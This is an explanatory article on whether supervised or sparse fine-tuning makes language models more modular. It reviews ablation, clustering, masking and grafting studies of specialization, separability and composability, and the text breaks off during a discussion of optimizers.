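# Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Make Neural Networks More Modular?

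## What would it mean for fine-tuning to make a network more modular?

In fine-tuning, a developer takes a neural network with broad abilities, such as a language model, and trains it further on a narrower set of examples, such as solved arithmetic problems or customer questions with good replies. The network usually gets better at the narrower job, but researchers disagree about whether its insides also become more orderly, with particular parts doing particular jobs. They disagree partly because the word "modular" covers several properties, and partly because the abbreviation SFT stands for two different training methods.

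### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them until the outputs improve. Most language models are transformers, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) describes as a stack of layers with two sub-layers each. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every layer revises the row of numbers that represents each token. In the first sub-layer, several attention heads work in parallel to bring in information from earlier tokens. The second sub-layer is a feed-forward block that processes each token on its own, and its intermediate values are called feed-forward neurons. Llama 2 7B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, with 32 attention heads per layer. Mistral-7B, which is similar in size, has 458,752 feed-forward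 neurons, according to *Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026).

Some models replace the single feed-forward block with several parallel ones, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores process it (*RouterInterp*, 2026). This design does not assign subjects to the experts, despite their name.

Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training. In this stage, most current language models learn to predict the next token across billions or trillions of tokens of text. The resulting model continues text, which is often not what a user wants. Xiao and Zhu point out that if the model is given an article and asked for a three-sentence summary, it will probably continue the article.

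### Kinds of fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on pairs: an input x and the output y that the developer wants for it. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, writes the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

L(θ) = − Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

θ stands for all the parameters, and p is the probability that the network currently gives to the desired output. If the output has several tokens, the logarithm is a sum with one term per token. A correct token adds about 0.11 to the loss if the network gives it probability 0.9, and about 2.3 if the network gives it probability 0.1. Input tokens add nothing, but the calculation is otherwise the same as in pre-training. Any gain in modularity would be a by-product, because the formula has no term for how the network is organized. For a given p, the loss is the same whether one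 distinct part of the network produced the output or the whole network did.

If the pairs all belong to one task, the run is task tuning. Chopra trained separate copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, each on a single task, including one on 2,000 examples of grade-school mathematics. Instruction tuning uses many kinds of request with good answers. Xiao and Zhu describe one such collection, FLAN, which draws 15 million examples from 1,836 tasks. *A Survey of Large Language Models in Discipline-specific Research* (2025) classes instruction tuning as a variant of supervised fine-tuning, and the loss is the same. The difference could still matter for modularity, because a run on one task includes no second task for the network to keep separate from the first.

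In full fine-tuning, every parameter can change. In sparse fine-tuning, only a chosen subnetwork can change, which is a subset of the parameters or of components such as attention heads. A mask lists ones for what is in the subnetwork and zeros for what is outside it. The training program multiplies each proposed adjustment by the matching mask entry, so everything outside the subnetwork keeps its pre-trained value. In *Composable Sparse Fine-Tuning for Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Ansell, Ponti and colleagues (2021) write the fine-tuned network as θ + φ, where θ is the list of pre-trained parameters and φ is an equally long list of changes, most of them zero. Methods for choosing the subnetwork vary; they choose the parameters that change most in a trial run of full fine-tuning.

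### One abbreviation for two methods

Supervised fine-tuning and sparse fine-tuning are both abbreviated SFT. *Scaling Sparse Fine-Tuning to Large Language Models* (Ansell, Vulić and colleagues, 2024) and *Leave it to the Specialist* (Xiao, Ansell and colleagues, 2025) both use SFT for the sparse method. In a footnote, Ansell, Vulić and colleagues call the overlap with supervised fine-tuning an "unfortunate confusion of nomenclature".

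"SFT" can mean supervised or sparse fine-tuning, and confusing the two can make a finding nonsensical. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that SFT produces dense weight changes, in which most parameters move. This is informative about supervised fine-tuning but would be a contradiction if SFT meant sparse fine-tuning. The claim that SFT makes networks modular is about sparse fine-tuning. *Examining Modularity in Multilingual LMs via Language-Specialized Subnetworks* (Choenni, Shutova and Garrette, 2023) describes sparse fine-tuning as "generally seen as a modularization technique", then disputes that view with its own experiment.

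"Supervised" describes the training data, while "sparse" describes which parameters may move. A training run can therefore be both, or one, or neither.

| Training data | Every parameter may change | Only a subnetwork may change |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs paired with desired outputs | Chopra's task tuning of Gemma 3 1B | Instruction tuning of Llama 2 by Ansell and colleagues in 2024 |
| Plain text | Continued pre-training, for example on text in one language | Language training by Ansell and colleagues in 2021 |

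The 2021 experiments fall in both rows. The team learned a sparse weight change for each task from labeled examples, and one for each language by training the network to guess hidden words in raw text. Xiao and colleagues also apply the same sparse method to 30,000 samples of general text and, separately, to labeled reasoning questions. Evidence about one axis does not carry over to the other, so we can't infer the effect of a mask from an experiment on supervised fine-tuning with every parameter free.

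### Specialization, separability and composability

*Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder, Vulić and Ponti, 2023) defines modularity as a correspondence between the strongly interconnected components of a system and the functions they perform. This definition also suits brains and computer hardware, but it is too coarse for describing the effects of fine-tuning because it does not distinguish between three properties, each of which a network can have without the others.

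Specialization is how much more a part serves one task, language or domain than others. For example, a neuron that is very active on Chinese text and nearly inactive on English text is specialized.

Separability is the degree to which removing a part harms its own function and spares the rest. Researchers test it by ablation, which means switching the part off, or replacing its output with something uninformative, and seeing what stops working. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) takes its standard from neuroscience, where researchers look for a double dissociation, in which damaging one part impairs the first function but spares the second, and damaging another part does the reverse. A one-way result is weaker evidence because the impaired function may simply be the more fragile of the two.

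A network can have specialized neurons even if its tasks can't be separated by switching those neurons off. In one of the small networks that Saha and colleagues trained on 11 cognitive tasks, about 30% of the neurons counted as specialized when they compared two unrelated tasks. But switching off neurons specialized for one task also harmed the other, so much that the score for double dissociation was zero. The researchers could separate the same two tasks when they removed weighted mixtures of neurons instead of individual ones. Whether a network counts as modular therefore depends on what researchers count as one of its parts.

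Composability is the degree to which parts, or the weight changes from separate trainings, still work in combination. Ansell and colleagues tested it in 2021 by adding two weight changes to a network, one for a task, learned from English examples, and one for another language, learned from raw text. They then ran the resulting network, θ + φ(task) + φ(language), on that task in that language, without any labeled examples in the language. Where this works, it saves a lot of training, since covering ten tasks in twenty languages would take 30 weight changes instead of 200 separately trained models. It can fail even if both weight changes are well specialized, because two changes that move the same parameters in different directions may interfere with each other. Ansell and colleagues argue that sparse changes run less of this risk because they overlap less.

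People who want modular networks usually want one of these properties most. Researchers who hope to inspect a network want specialization, so that they can study one skill by studying one part. Those who want to remove an unwanted behavior need separability, so that they don't remove useful abilities with it. The *Modular Deep Learning* survey emphasizes interference most. When a network trains on several tasks together, the adjustments for one can undo the adjustments for another. This problem is severe enough in models that cover very many languages that researchers call it the "curse of multilinguality". One remedy is to give each language its own module, which also lets developers update one language later without affecting the others.

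### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical network does arithmetic and translation, and has two groups of attention heads, A and B. Before and after fine-tuning, a researcher switches off one group at a time and records how many percentage points of accuracy each task loses. The table shows two possible results after fine-tuning.

| State of the network | Group switched off | Arithmetic loses | Translation loses |
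|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | A | 20 | 15 |
| | B | 14 | 22 |
| After, if the groups separate | A | 30 | 3 |
| | B | 2 | 28 |
| After, if they do not | A | 35 | 30 |
| | B | 29 | 37 |

Before fine-tuning, group A contributes more to arithmetic and group B more to translation, but both tasks depend on both groups. Switching off a group lowers the score on its main task by 21 points on average and the score on the other task by 14.5, a gap of 6.5.

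If the groups separate, the average damage to a group's own task rises to 29 points and the damage to the other task falls to 2.5. This is a double dissociation, and the network has become more modular. If the groups do not separate, fine-tuning has made both tasks depend more heavily on both groups. Own-task damage and other-task damage each rise by 15 points, to 36 and 29.5, so the gap between them stays at 6.5. A researcher who looked only at own-task damage might report sharper specialization, because it rises even more here than when the groups separate.

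Real studies use larger versions of this table. Armstrong and colleagues build a "damage matrix", with a row for each set of neurons they switch off and a column for each domain they then test. From every entry they subtract the damage caused by switching off an equally large random set of neurons, since switching off any neurons does some harm. They then compare the average on the diagonal, where the neurons switched off are those of the domain being tested, with the average off it. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, make a similar comparison using 46 tasks in four domains. They disable the neurons that matter most for one task, then compare the accuracy lost on other tasks in the same domain with the accuracy lost on tasks in other domains.

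Comparing test results from before and after fine-tuning can mislead. Fine-tuning might move arithmetic out of group A into heads that belong to neither group. Switching off A would then do little harm, and the network would look less modular even though the arithmetic had only moved. The researcher can search for the relevant heads again after fine-tuning, but would then be comparing two different sets of heads. The table also doesn't measure composability, which needs a test that combines parts from separate trainings.

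### Which comparisons answer the question

Modules found in a fine-tuned network may have been there before fine-tuning. The three models that Armstrong and colleagues examined were all instruction-tuned, so the damage matrices alone cannot separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of pre-training. The direct test is to compare the same model before and after tuning. Chopra's study does this for supervised fine-tuning, but it measures how far the model's internal representations moved, and they could move a long way without changing how modular the network is.

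Learning what the mask contributes requires comparing sparse and full fine-tuning from the same starting point and on the same data. Choenni and colleagues base their doubts about the sparse method on such a comparison with a multilingual model.

The two comparisons can give different answers. Suppose the gap in the invented example is 6.5 points in the untuned network, 3 after full fine-tuning and 5 after sparse fine-tuning. Sparse fine-tuning would then leave the network more modular than full fine-tuning does, but less modular than it was before tuning.

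## How is modularity measured, and how much do trained networks already have?

To tell whether fine-tuning makes a network more modular, researchers need a way to measure modularity and an estimate of how modular the network already was. Early on, they examined the connections between neurons in small image classifiers. More recently, they have disabled a few thousand neurons in a large language model and recorded which abilities get worse.

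### Clusters in the wiring

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a trained network as a map of connections. Each neuron is a point on the map, and the strength of the link between two neurons is the absolute value of the weight that connects them. An algorithm sorts the neurons into k groups, X₁ to Xₖ, and tries to keep a quantity called the normalized cut low:

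n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the links that leave group i, and vol(Xᵢ) is the total strength of all links of the neurons in that group. Each term is therefore the share of a group's connection strength that goes to neurons outside the group. The sum of these terms is 0 if there are no links between groups, and it cannot exceed k. The team used 12 groups, and their simplest networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4 before training, so on average about 86% of a group's connection strength went to other groups.

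Training usually lowered the score. But a few strong weights among many weak ones can also lower it, regardless of their positions, so the team compared each network with copies of it that had their weights shuffled. Simple networks trained with dropout, which disables random neurons during training, often scored lower than all 50 of their shuffled copies. Large classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, reliably scored lower than 99 out of 100 shuffled copies. Most mid-sized classifiers showed no clear difference. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier paper on the same method, describes trained networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

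A cluster in the wiring doesn't necessarily have its own function, because the calculation uses only the weights, not how the network processes its inputs. Filan and colleagues looked for a connection between clustering and function by training networks on pairs of handwritten digits placed side by side. Networks that had to add the two digits, a task that encourages processing each half separately, were more clustered relative to their shuffled copies than networks that saw the same digit twice. The results were ambiguous when the team mixed two datasets, which is closer to instruction tuning.

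### Subnetworks that can do one job

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, objected that two tasks can use the same neurons but different weights, so they searched for separate weights instead. After training a network, they froze its weights and learned a mask that selects which ones to keep for one task. Each weight started with a 90% chance of being kept. They then trained the mask to reduce the error on that task, with a small penalty for each weight kept, so that only the weights the task needed would remain. Inverting the mask removes those weights and shows what the rest of the network can still do. Unlike sparse fine-tuning, this method only selects weights and does not change them.

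The team tested whether a network uses different weights for different functions, and whether it reuses the same weights when it needs the same function again. They found some separation but very little reuse. In one experiment, a network received four numbers and had to add the first pair and, separately, the second pair. Removing the weights for the first sum cut accuracy on that sum to 20% and left the second at 94%. In a recurrent network, which processes its input in repeated steps, the figures were 2% and 100%. The two sets of weights are excellent modules by the standard of double dissociation, but the network had learned addition twice instead of using one module for both sums.

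In these experiments, the amount of sharing between two tasks depended more on whether they used the same inputs and outputs than on whether they required the same operation. A fine-tuned network could therefore acquire a separable part that handles a new format rather than a new skill. Finding a separable part with an ablation test doesn't establish whether it handles a format or a skill.

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) tested whether a network that learns a compound rule also learns its components as separate parts. Each question showed four images, three of which followed a rule such as "one shape is inside the other and touches it", and the network had to pick the odd one out. The researchers then learned a mask that isolates a subnetwork for one component, such as "inside". If that component is a separate part, the subnetwork alone should do better on questions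 that depend on "inside" than on questions that depend on contact. With the subnetwork removed, the remaining network should do better on the contact questions. They ran the same tests on BERT-Small, a four-layer language model, using rules of grammatical agreement between words.

Many, but not all, of the networks passed. In one image network that had learned a rule about number and contact, contact had its own small subnetwork, while number was spread more widely. Three sets of results did not differ significantly from the same analysis of a randomly initialized network. This control is important because a search through millions of weights can find a subnetwork that performs a task even if training didn't create one.

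Lepori and colleagues also trained some copies of BERT-Small on the grammar tasks from random weights and fully fine-tuned others from pre-trained weights on the same tasks, using labeled examples. The pre-trained copies produced separable subnetworks more consistently on every language task, but pre-training gave no such benefit on the image tasks. At least for language, some of the modularity in a fine-tuned model seems to depend on pre-training. The comparison does not show what fine-tuning itself contributed, because both groups learned the tasks and the researchers did not measure the pre-trained network's modularity before fine-tuning.

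### Neurons for kinds of reasoning

Two studies from August 2026 applied ablation to much larger language models. Han and colleagues used 46 tasks in four domains: 8 in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning. They chose these domains because each corresponds to a different network in the human brain. Their six models have 24 billion to 123 billion parameters.

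They built every task from minimal pairs, which are two versions of a question that differ in one detail and have different answers. "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =" form such a pair. For each neuron, they then calculated

attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient is how much the model's preference for the right answer changes when the neuron's activation rises slightly. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 on the original question and 0.5 on the alternative, and each unit of activation adds 0.2 to the preference for the right answer. The activations differ by 1.5, so the neuron's attribution is 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. A neuron that reacts to the changed detail without affecting the answer scores zero, and so does a neuron that affects the answer but is equally active on both versions. This method, called attribution patching, estimates the effect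 of replacing each neuron's activation with its value from the other version, without running millions of separate replacements.

For each task, the team listed the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores, which is between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. For two lists of 2,000 neurons, that means about 460 shared neurons within a domain and about 120 across domains. Two random lists of that size from a model with 2 million neurons would share about two. So the domains are far from separate, even though tasks in the same domain share many more neurons.

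The team then disabled each task's listed neurons while the model performed another task, by setting each one to the value it would have had on the alternative version of the question. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

| Domain of the disabled neurons | Loss on other tasks in the domain (points) | Loss on tasks in other domains (points) |
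|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning dominates the overall average because its 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 same-domain comparisons. If each domain counted equally, the loss within domains would be about 19 points. The difference between the two columns was not statistically significant for social reasoning.

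The size of the losses also depends on the ablation method. Replacing a neuron's activation with its value from the alternative question removes information and also pushes the model towards a specific wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, one of the models, this replacement lowered performance on formal reasoning, the neurons' own domain, by 32.9 points. Setting the same neurons to zero lowered it by 6.2 points, and setting them to their average activation lowered it by 8.0. Losses on other domains also shrank, to 0.7 and 0.6 points respectively, so they remained much smaller than the losses within the domain. The percentages in the table are useful for comparing columns, but they don't measure what share of an ability depends on those neurons.

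In one example of this dissociation, the team disabled a larger set of neurons than before and asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When the team disabled its language neurons, the model gave correct physics in faulty grammar, whereas disabling its physical-reasoning neurons led it to write grammatical sentences that reached wrong conclusions.

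Tasks in the same domain also tend to use similar words, which could produce overlapping neurons without any shared reasoning. To check this, Han and colleagues sorted the tasks into four groups by how similar their prompts were. They then scored how well the groups matched the four domains, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The best text-based method, which compares the meanings of whole sentences, scored 0.39, while grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78. Similar wording therefore explains only part of the pattern.

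The second check used GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 did well on the language tasks but usually gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning question. Its neurons separated language from everything else but showed little sign of separating the three kinds of reasoning. The team concludes that the modules depend on the model's ability to do the tasks and are not an artifact of the questions.

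Other evidence suggests that the language domain is less unified than the averages imply. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) searched five models for the smallest part of each that could perform each of ten tasks. The parts for grammar-like tasks overlapped little with those for tasks such as reasoning and recalling facts, but they also overlapped little with each other. The grammar-like tasks separated more clearly from the other group when the researchers tested whether the part for one task could perform another. This fits Han and colleagues' finding that two language tasks shared only 9.9% of their listed neurons.

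### Neurons for languages, code and school subjects

Armstrong and colleagues used smaller models and a different way of choosing neurons. They examined 939,008 feed-forward neurons in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B and compared two sets of four domains. One set consists of school subjects (quantitative reasoning, biomedical science, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science), and the other of English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code.

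For every neuron n and domain d, they measured the average size of the neuron's activation, M(d, n), and turned it into a share:

share(d, n) = M(d, n) / Σ M(d′, n)

The sum runs over all four domains, so a neuron with no preference has a share of 0.25 in each. A neuron that averages 0.9 on Chinese and 0.2 on each of the others has a share of 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.60 for Chinese. The team counted neurons with a share above 0.60 as strongly selective. They left out the 0.1% of neurons with the highest activation overall, because disabling those harms every domain.

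For school subjects, no neuron exceeded 0.60, and in each model 99% of neurons had a highest share of 0.388 or less. For languages and code, between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons exceeded 0.60.

The team then disabled the 2% of neurons that leaned most towards each domain and filled in the damage matrix:

damage(d′ → d) = loss on d without the neurons for d′ − loss on d without equally many random neurons

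The loss is again the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability, but here the researchers averaged it over a text and measured it in units called nats. An increase of 1 nat divides the typical probability by about 2.7. For school subjects, they used accuracy on multiple-choice questions instead.

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly selective neurons, school subjects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
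| Strongly selective neurons, languages and code | 1.14% | 0.65% | 0.84% |
| Average damage to the same language or code (nats) | 1.82 | 2.19 | 3.37 |
| Average damage to the others (nats) | −0.012 | −0.060 | 0.006 |

The negative values mean that disabling these neurons did slightly less harm to the other domains than disabling random ones. The largest effect was in Mistral-7B, where disabling the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 nats, which divides the typical probability of a correct token by more than 5,000. The loss on English rose by 0.013 nats.

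For school subjects, disabling a subject's neurons harmed that subject, on average, at most 2.4 times as much as it harmed the others. Armstrong and colleagues describe these damage matrices as flat, which is a little strong for a ratio of 2.4, but the contrast with languages is still very large.

Results on arithmetic word problems suggest that the languages are not fully self-contained. The team tested the models on 150 grade-school math questions from GSM8K. Although the questions are written in English, disabling the code neurons had the largest effect in all three models.

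| Neurons disabled | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 37.3% | 40.7% |
| Random | 36.0% | 29.3% | 34.0% |
| Code | 18.7% | 5.3% | 18.0% |
| English | 37.3% | 16.0% | 32.0% |
| Chinese | 34.7% | 19.3% | 34.7% |

Disabling the code neurons lowered accuracy by 17.3, 24.0 and 16.0 points more than disabling random neurons did. The models apparently use the code neurons for a kind of step-by-step calculation that is useful in both programs and word problems. Han and colleagues likewise found that mathematics and code share many neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, disabling the English or Chinese neurons also lowered accuracy, by 13.3 and 10.0 points. The researchers suggest, without checking, that Llama's Chinese training text contained more mathematics. With only 150 questions, chance can shift a score by several points. For example, disabling random neurons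 raised Qwen's accuracy from 30.7% to 36.0%.

Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference between languages and subjects to the tokens in the training data. Chinese text and Python code use largely different tokens, so they update different parameters during training. Biology and physics questions share most of their vocabulary and all of their grammar. The explanation is plausible, but the team examined only already trained models and did not train any on data with more or less token overlap.

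### Decodable but not separable

A linear classifier could identify the school subject of a question from a model's internal activations alone, with more than 85% accuracy. But the researchers could not find neurons whose removal would impair performance on one subject without affecting the others.

Suppose that 1,000 neurons each have an average activation of about 1, and that each is on average 10% more active on biology questions than on history questions. Suppose also that each neuron's activation varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the others. The activation of any one neuron is then almost no help in identifying the subject. But the average over all 1,000 has a standard deviation of only about 0.03, compared with a difference of 0.1 between subjects, so a classifier that uses the average would be right about 94% of the time. No neuron in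 this example comes close to a share of 0.60, and answering history questions may also depend on all 1,000.

Decoding therefore shows that the activations differ somewhere, but only ablation can show whether parts of the network are separable. A classifier may tell two tasks apart more easily after fine-tuning even if the network has gained no separable parts.

An unsuccessful search for neurons is not conclusive either, since a module can be a weighted mixture of neurons. Saha and colleagues looked for such mixtures in language models, using pairs of sentences that shared either meaning or grammatical structure. They tried to divide the model's activations into a part for structure and a part for meaning, then tested how much better the structure part was than the meaning part at finding sentences with the same structure. On their scale, 0 means no advantage and 1 means that only the structure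 part finds any matches. In one model, sorting individual neurons into two groups gave 0.33. Rotating the activations first, so that each new dimension could mix many neurons, raised the score to 0.85.

School subjects might separate in the same way, although Armstrong and colleagues tested only sets of individual neurons. In language models, Saha and colleagues tested whether each part could find matching sentences, but they did not remove a part and check what the model could no longer do. They did run that test on their small recurrent networks.

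### Why the two studies seem to disagree

One team found distinct neurons for different kinds of reasoning, and the other found none for different school subjects. Both findings can be right because the teams chose neurons and divided up the tasks differently.

A neuron might have an activation of 10 on all English text and 11 when a particular digit appears in a sum. Its average activation is nearly the same for every school subject, so its share stays near 0.25 and the method of Armstrong and colleagues does not select it. In a minimal pair, the constant 10 cancels out. If the remaining difference of 1 strongly influences the answer, the neuron ranks near the top of Han and colleagues' list for arithmetic. They also measure at the last token before the answer, while average activation includes every token of the question. On most of those tokens, the model is processing English, which every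 subject requires.

The categories also differ. School subjects do not correspond neatly to kinds of reasoning, since the quantitative category contains abstract algebra, physics and formal logic, and questions about both medicine and history require a model to recall facts. Han and colleagues instead grouped tasks that draw on the same brain network in people and filtered out questions that a model could not answer in both versions.

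Some of the disagreement probably comes from how many neurons each study disabled. In Qwen2.5-32B, disabling the top 0.1% of neurons did 9.0 times as much damage within a domain as across domains. The ratio fell to 4.7 with the top 1% and 2.6 with the top 5%. Armstrong and colleagues disabled 2% and found ratios of up to 2.4 for school subjects. The studies also differ in selection method, categories and model size, any of which could explain the remaining gap. Running both selection methods on the same model and tasks would separate these explanations.

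### What studies of tuned models leave open

The six large models that Han and colleagues tested and the three that Armstrong and colleagues examined had all been instruction-tuned. The language models in the other studies either had not been instruction-tuned or came in both tuned and untuned versions.

| Study | Language models | State when measured |
|---|---|---|
| Lepori and colleagues | BERT-Small | Trained on the task, with or without pre-training |
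| Saha and colleagues | Pythia and GPT-2 models | Pre-trained only |
| Han and colleagues | Six models from 24B to 123B | Instruction-tuned |
| Han and colleagues, baseline | GPT-2 | Pre-trained only |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Three models from 1.5B to 7B | Instruction-tuned |

The overlaps of 12.9% and 3.0% were therefore measured after tuning, and the gap between them could have been smaller or larger before. Han and colleagues used tuned models because those models answer the questions reliably. They cite earlier work, including a paper by Hanna and colleagues, for the view that instruction tuning largely preserves the parts of a model that perform a task. If so, most of the modularity they found came from pre-training, but they did not test the untuned versions of their six models.

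Unlike the other models, GPT-2 had no instruction tuning, and it lacked reasoning modules. But comparing it with the others cannot isolate the effect of tuning, because GPT-2 is also about 200 to 1,000 times smaller, learned from much less text and fails at most of the tasks. Any of these differences could explain the missing modules. GPT-2 did have distinct neurons for language, so some separation can exist without tuning.

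"Instruction-tuned" also covers more than supervised fine-tuning. The developers of Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, two of the model families Han and colleagues used, followed supervised fine-tuning with training on comparisons between better and worse answers. Even comparing the pre-trained and released versions would combine the effects of these stages.

In Armstrong and colleagues' instruction-tuned models, Spanish and Chinese neurons are concentrated in the final layers, whereas earlier research on base models found language neurons in both the first and last layers. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning absorbed the early neurons into parts that all languages share. If this is correct, tuning made the first layers less specialized by language.

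But the earlier research used different models and a different method to identify language neurons, and either difference could change the pattern across layers. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is indirect and that they have not shown that their findings hold for base models.

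## Does supervised fine-tuning store a new skill in a small, separate part of the network?

Switching off neurons in a tuned model shows which parts it depends on, but not which of them came from fine-tuning. Another approach is to search the weight changes from fine-tuning for a small set that reproduces the new skill. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues, 2023) did this with RoBERTa-base and found that fewer than 8,500 weight changes could reproduce most of a skill. This study is still the main evidence that supervised fine-tuning stores skills in small regions, although RoBERTa-base dates from 2019 and has only about 100 million parameters.

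### How grafting works

Grafting combines a pre-trained network with a fine-tuned copy of it:

θ(graft) = γ ⊙ θ(tuned) + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ(pre)

The mask γ has a one or a zero for every parameter, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If fine-tuning moved a parameter from 0.300 to 0.304, the grafted network uses 0.304 if that parameter's mask entry is one and 0.300 if it is zero. An equivalent formula is θ(pre) + γ ⊙ (θ(tuned) − θ(pre)), which keeps the weight changes where γ is one and cancels the rest.

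Grafting differs from pruning, which sets every parameter outside the mask to zero and so also deletes what the network learned in pre-training. When the team pruned without retraining, even networks that kept 90% of their parameters failed at the task. A graft only has to cover what fine-tuning added. Grafting also differs from sparse fine-tuning, where the mask limits which parameters training can change. The team first ran ordinary supervised fine-tuning with almost every parameter free to change, then looked for a mask.

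They learned the mask by gradient descent. For most experiments, they started with a base mask containing the 0.001% of parameters that had moved furthest. They then gave each parameter an adjustable score S, which the sigmoid function σ squeezes into the range from 0 to 1:

γ = γ(base) × (1 − σ(S)) + (1 − γ(base)) × σ(S)

σ(S) starts close to 0 everywhere, so the mask initially equals the base mask. If σ(S) rises towards 1 for a parameter, that parameter's mask entry flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The team adjusted the scores S for 100 steps to reduce the grafted network's errors on labeled examples of the task, leaving the weights unchanged. Few entries flip in 100 steps, so the mask stays small.

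### A small region for a single task

The team fine-tuned RoBERTa-base separately on 13 classification tasks, including sentiment, news topics and whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, they learned a mask covering at most 0.01% of the parameters. On the 12 tasks trained with 4,096 examples per class, every grafted network kept more than 95% of the tuned network's score. With 64 examples per class, three of the 13 fell slightly short, at 93% or 94%.

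These percentages overstate what the region contributes, because the pre-trained network already gets many answers right. Grafting a random 0.01% of the weight changes barely alters the network, so the resulting score is a reasonable estimate of how well the pre-trained network scores.

| Task | Random 0.01% | Learned 0.01% | All weight changes | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 77.8 | 92.4 | 92.3 | 101% |
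| AG News (topic of a news item) | 65.8 | 91.1 | 92.7 | 94% |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 50.7 | 84.7 | 88.0 | 91% |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 51.6 | 76.3 | 79.6 | 88% |

By this measure, the learned regions still account for 91% of what fine-tuning added on QNLI [(84.7 − 50.7) / (88.0 − 50.7)].

The discarded weight changes do affect performance, however. The team tested the QNLI networks on SNLI, a related task about pairs of sentences, without training them on it. The fully tuned network scored 62.1% and the grafted one 80.1%. Much of what the graft leaves out therefore seems specific to the training set, which fits the team's view that the region holds the core of the skill.

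The region is small, but its parameters are spread across many layers, mostly in the middle of the network. They belong mainly to the attention heads, the feed-forward blocks and the normalization steps that rescale activations.

### Several skills in one network

Testing whether skills are separate from each other requires more than one task, so Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of RoBERTa-base on eight datasets together and learned a mask for each dataset. The regions selected by the masks overlapped very little, though those for similar tasks overlapped somewhat more.

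Low overlap between small regions is weak evidence of modularity, because two random regions of 8,500 parameters in a network of 85 million would share only about one parameter. The overlap between the learned regions also grew when the team started from larger base masks.

Grafting one region at a time is a better test. The team measured how much of the multi-task network's improvement each region delivered on each task:

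relative gain = (graft − pre-trained) / (multi-task − pre-trained)

If accuracy is 50% before tuning, 90% after multi-task tuning and 78% with the graft, the relative gain is 28 / 40 = 0.7. Each region helped its own task and a few related ones, though some of these effects went in only one direction. For example, the region for MRPC, a task about paraphrased sentences, helped with QQP, but the QQP region did not help with MRPC.

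The team also combined the regions for several tasks after learning each mask separately. Across five groups of tasks, the combined regions kept around 70% of the gains on the chosen tasks and related ones, but gave little benefit on the others. Ten more steps of mask learning raised the 70% to about 80%. All the regions took their values from the same multi-task network, so this is evidence that regions from one training run can be combined.

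In a third experiment, the team trained a network on three tasks in sequence, which often makes a network forget the earlier ones. They first found a region for each task in a separate run. Then, for each task, they trained only the parameters in its region that were not in any earlier task's region.

| Training | QNLI (first) | AG News (second) | SST-2 (third) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 88.0 | 93.1 | 92.1 |
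| Ordinary training in sequence | 67.5 | 87.6 | 92.0 |
| Training only inside the regions | 86.5 | 90.8 | 92.5 |

The QNLI score fell by about 20 points with ordinary training, but by only 1.5 with training inside the regions. However, the test procedure ruled out forgetting, because the team tested QNLI after resetting everything outside its region to its pre-trained value, which erased whatever the network had learned since. The result shows that a tiny region is enough to learn each task and that SST-2 works alongside the two earlier regions, but not that one unchanged network can do all three tasks. The experiment is also a form of sparse fine-tuning, so it is not direct evidence about where full fine-tuning stores a skill.

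### The optimizer changes the result

The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Most of these experiments used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Developers of large language models more often use AdamW, which also divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. If one parameter's gradient is consistently 100 times smaller than another's, SGD moves it about 100 times less, but AdamW moves both by similar amounts.

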